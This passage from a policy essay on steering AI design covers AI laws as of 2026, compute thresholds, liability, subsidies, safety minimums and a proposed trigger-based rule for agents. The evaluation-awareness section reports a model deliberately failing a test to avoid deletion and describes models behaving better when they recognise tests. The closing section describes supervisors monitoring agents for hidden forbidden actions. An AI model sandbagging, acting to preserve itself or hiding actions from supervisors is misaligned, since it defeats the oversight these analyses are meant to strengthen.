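Bryan and Teodoridis use the light-water reactor as their historical example. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", which made it harder to prove any other design. This is a good argument against approving only familiar AI architectures. But Bryan and Teodoridis also expect companies to race to market when other people bear the risk, so the example does not show that governments should do nothing.

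### Choosing the moment

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments postpone most decisions about AI and spend heavily on the ability to make them well. They argue that nobody knows what powerful AI systems will be able to do, that early rules tend to stay in place, and that a government needs years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. They would first have companies report to the government, then add independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Reporting can be a small burden, since they estimate that an abandoned American rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

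This is close to Paul David's advice to improve the information first. But waiting makes sense only if the market is unlikely to settle on a design in the meantime, and training inspectors doesn't keep a rival design in development. If every large developer moved to hidden reasoning during the next three years, a well-staffed agency would understand the change but have no competitive alternative to point to. A government that waits should therefore also pay someone to keep at least one alternative working at a useful scale.

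There may be no single moment of lock-in, because readable reasoning is losing its value gradually. An agency that measures that value at every major release will at least notice the decline while companies can still change their plans.

### The law in December 2026

None of the main AI laws requires a particular architecture:

| Jurisdiction | What triggers the main duties | What the law or proposal requires |
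|---|---|---|
| European Union | How people use a system; for general-purpose models, also the computing power used in training | Risk management for high-risk uses; testing and incident reports for the largest models |
| California | Training a very large model, with more duties for companies with high revenue | A published safety framework and incident reports |
| New York and Illinois | Developing the most powerful models | Similar duties to California's |
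| United States (federal) | No comprehensive law | A draft bill proposed audits of leading developers |
| China | Not yet settled | Announced safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems |

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system broadly enough to cover both machine learning and hand-written logic. The EU meant to regulate uses, such as marking exams or screening migrants, whatever the technology behind them. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that the first draft, from 2021, was over 100 pages long and did not contain the words "large language model". After ChatGPT appeared, a single model could serve thousands of uses that the draft had not listed.

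Legislators added duties for general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act, with stricter ones for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. France, Germany and Italy at first objected, arguing that the law should regulate applications rather than the technology itself. The threshold departs from technology neutrality, but without the new duties the law would have missed much of the most capable AI. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Standards bodies write much of the detail for high-risk uses, and industry has a large role in them, so companies may influence design there with little public attention.

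In the United States, the states have moved first. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies must disclose how they manage serious risks but can choose their own architecture. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's law lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), how officials apply the remaining provisions could influence other governments.

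Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three state laws let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, if such standards appear. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that it drew opposition from House Democrats within hours. President Trump warned states in late 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later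 they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set life-cycle standards for AI. These standards could cover training and internal design as well as finished products, but it is not clear from the announcement alone whether they will.

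### Accidental steering by computing thresholds

A rule can influence design even if nobody intends it to. Suppose Model X takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. Model Y takes 0.8 × 10²⁵ but spends ten times as long reasoning about each question, and the two perform equally well. Under the European threshold, only X automatically faces the stricter duties. The Commission can designate Y as well, but it has to justify doing so. A company near the threshold therefore has a reason to prefer Y's design, even though no official has judged it safer. European broadcasters once avoided a television standard in a similar way, by using satellites just outside its scope. If Y writes out its reasoning, a shift toward its design might even help supervisors, because they could read that reasoning.

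*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses this weakness to argue for regulating companies instead of models. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed an earlier bill with a computing threshold. OpenAI had just introduced o1, a model that improves when it has more time to think, and a much smaller version that beat many larger models at maths and coding. The computing power used in training is also hard to measure, because officials would have to decide whether to count failed runs or the computing power used to generate artificial training data.

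One sample rule would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, or roughly five to ten firms in the United States. Its proponents compare such firms to banks, which can make a safe product risky overnight by managing it badly, whereas a packaged medicine rarely changes after it leaves the factory. A rule for companies can also cover dangers that no model test would find, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages the security system.

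A company cannot escape a spending trigger by splitting one large model into a hundred small ones, but the trigger could miss a small company with a cheap and dangerous method. Winter and Bullock note that the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind its R1 system. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open what the covered companies should have to do, so their proposal does not specify which designs to encourage.

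### Choosing an instrument

A government has at least eight ways to influence AI design:

| Instrument | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Design mandate or ban | Inspectors can check simple features, such as a system's permissions | Officials may ban the design that would have proved safest |
| Required test result | Companies can use any design that passes | A system may behave better in tests than in use |
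| Heavier duties for riskier designs | Riskier designs stay available for comparison | Companies will redesign to fall outside the definition |
| Liability for harm | Companies act on knowledge that officials lack | Companies cannot pay for the largest disasters |
| Public purchase | A ministry can set terms for its own systems at once | Its needs may differ from everyone else's |
| Tax credits | They are easier to pass than restrictions | Companies can relabel ordinary research as safety work |
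| Research funding | It keeps unprofitable alternatives alive | The result may never reach a product |
| Open contest | Rival teams look hard for each other's faults | Judges may disagree about what counts as a fault |

Bans are better suited to the system around a model than to the model's internals. If a rule forbids agents from altering their own activity logs, an inspector can check whether they comply. A ban on hidden reasoning would be much harder to apply, because some models combine hidden reasoning with written reasoning.

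Bryan and Teodoridis report that economic theory favours liability over bans when nobody knows how a technology will develop. They would restrict developers in advance only for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms. But liability also affects which design companies choose, and sometimes leads them to the worse one. Suppose Design A would bring benefits of 100 and cause visible harm of 40, while Design B would bring benefits of 50 and cause harm of 30 that nobody has yet noticed. If companies keep half the benefits and pay for all visible harm, they earn 10 from A and 25 from B, so they choose B, although A is worth 60 to society and B only 20.

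Liability is even weaker against disasters. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it. If the chance of this is one in a thousand each year, the expected damage is $500 million a year, but the company faces only $50 million of it. So it would turn down a safer design that removed the risk for $100 million a year. Compulsory insurance could make the company bear more of the expected damage, if an insurer were willing to cover it.

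*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) favors steering AI design with rewards, partly because American politicians are reluctant to impose restrictions. Its proposal is based on the 1983 Orphan Drug Act, whose tax credit led rich pharmaceutical companies to work on rare diseases. AI companies are also rich, but they may not spend their money on safety. OpenAI, for example, promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and, according to Arbel, later gave it 1 to 2%.

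Arbel admits that many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability, but thinks companies would have little reason to cheat for a modest subsidy. This seems too hopeful, because relabelling work that a company would have done anyway costs almost nothing. A government could limit the subsidy to tools that the company publishes and that outsiders have used successfully.

Arbel also proposes a credit for customers who use certified systems, perhaps 10% of the price. If a certified system costs $1.20 per task and its rival costs $1.00, the credit brings the price down to $1.08. It would change the outcome when two designs are closely matched but not when one is far behind, as Arthur's model of adoption also predicts. Foreign companies could earn the credit too, which is an advantage. Arbel says American energy-efficiency incentives led Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers to redesign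 their products.

Research funding is the easiest form of support to redirect, as Britain showed when it narrowed the aims of its Safeguarded AI programme. A contest could then test the systems that the research produced. Each team would try to make its rivals' systems take a forbidden action without the supervisors noticing. Whether a system took a forbidden action is easier to dispute than whether a cipher was broken, so the organisers would need to list the forbidden actions before anyone entered.

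### Rules for developers and for their customers

Most AI products pass through at least two companies. A developer trains a general model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular setting, such as hospitals. The specialist can change the system around the model, but the developer has already settled the model's internal design and most of its training. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.

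In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer raises it from zero to x, and the specialist then raises it from x to y. Customers pay more for safer products, so revenue equals y. Each company's cost is the square of its own improvement, so a big improvement costs much more than two small ones. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are

developer: y/2 − x²

specialist: y/2 − (y − x)²

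Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can add nothing, because the specialist will make up the whole difference rather than lose the sale. The developer's revenue drops slightly, and its cost falls to zero.

| Minimum safety level | Developer raises safety to | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
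|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.80 for the specialist only | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum can reduce safety by more than the drop from 0.50 to 0.49. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe, and a minimum just above 0.375 cuts safety by almost a quarter. A minimum of 0.80 improves safety but leaves the specialist with no profit.

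The outcome in the last row is better for everyone. Both companies would gain if each did more, but without a rule, neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. This may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire however the two companies share the revenue, as long as each gets some of it. The result depends on the developer voluntarily making some effort that the rule could reduce, and the developer would make none if customers paid nothing for safety. The model also assumes that a regulator can measure safety perfectly. Even so, the result is a good reason not to regulate only hospitals, banks and other users. They could add filters and human checks, but the developer would have less reason to pay for a safer architecture.

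### Systems that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use and adjust its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test. A hidden note said the developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed.

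This makes a required test result harder to rely on. Suppose two models each take a forbidden action in 1% of ordinary tasks, but in only 0.2% of tasks that they recognise as tests. The first recognises 40% of tests and the second recognises 90%. Their measured rates would be

first model: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.2% = 0.68%

second model: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.28%

A limit of 0.5% would exclude the first model and allow the second, although they are equally dangerous in use. Over several generations, such a limit would favour designs that are good at spotting tests. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect tests, but an AI model can learn to do so without anyone intending it.

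When Anthropic examined automated audits of its Claude Mythos 5.2 using readings of the model's internal state, it found that in 43% of the transcripts the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The 43% figure therefore can't be used to correct a test score.

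Testers could measure the effect by giving a model the same task with and without clues that it is a test. They could also hide tests among copies of real work. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals as well as their answers. These methods all take people and computing power, and Axios reports that testers are already under pressure from rising computing costs and the pace of new releases. Watching systems in ordinary use would be a useful second check, but AISI reported in December 2026 that this too is becoming harder.

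### Where the historical comparison fails

Europe took nine years to get from its first GSM working group to its first network, but an AI company can change its training method within months. A rule that names a design may therefore be out of date before it takes effect. Mistakes can also be easier to correct in AI. A refrigerator keeps its refrigerant for 15 years, but a company that runs its model in its own data centres can replace it for every customer in a day. This advantage disappears if the company publishes the model, because nobody can recall the copies.

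AI has so few leading developers that inspectors could know each of them well. But regulators may depend on those companies for most of what they know, as the EPA once depended on carmakers. Companies that sell monitoring tools for AI could give regulators a second opinion, as catalyst makers did for the EPA.

AI developers could more easily avoid regulation by moving abroad than carmakers could avoid the exhaust limits, which applied to every car sold in the country, wherever it was made. A rule on AI systems sold to local hospitals would work the same way, but a company could avoid a rule on training by training its model elsewhere. Even a sales rule would not cover a developer that uses its most powerful model only internally, which is one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasons for regulating the company as a whole.

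### A rule with a trigger and an expiry date

Winter and Bullock recommend conditional rules, which take effect only if a stated event occurs. One for AI agents might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Provision |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and sell agents that can make payments or alter records without a person's approval |
| Trigger | In two successive half-yearly tests, supervisors miss more than 10% of forbidden actions by agents from at least two companies |
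| Measure | Supervisors must catch at least 371 of 400 forbidden actions, while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of honest tasks |
| Consequence of failing | A person must approve each payment or change to a record |
| Expiry | 31 December 2029, unless the legislature votes by June 2029 to renew the rule |

In each trial, independent testers would give the agent an ordinary task and secretly instruct it to do something forbidden too, such as paying an unlisted account. Supervisors would have a fixed budget and could use any evidence they chose. To pass, they would have to catch at least 371 of 400 forbidden actions. Supervisors who catch 90% of such actions on average would pass about 4% of the time, and those who catch 95% would pass about 98% of the time. A limit on false alarms would stop supervisors from passing by flagging every task.

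The rule would affect which architectures companies choose, even though it names none. A developer whose model writes out its reasoning might spend less to pass. A developer with a hidden-state model could still pass by finding a reliable way to read its internal numbers. A company could also take its agent outside the rule by removing the agent's power to make payments or alter records.

Test awareness remains a weakness, since an agent that recognises a trial might hide its actions less skilfully than it would in ordinary use. Testers could check for this by comparing the agent's skill at hiding with its skill at honest tasks of similar difficulty, and by examining a random sample of records from ordinary use. If they found a large difference, the agency should require human approval until somebody produced a better test.

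The rule would expire on a set date, like the American tax credit for blending ethanol, and the June deadline would give companies six months' notice. If the test no longer measured anything useful by then, the legislature could let the rule lapse.
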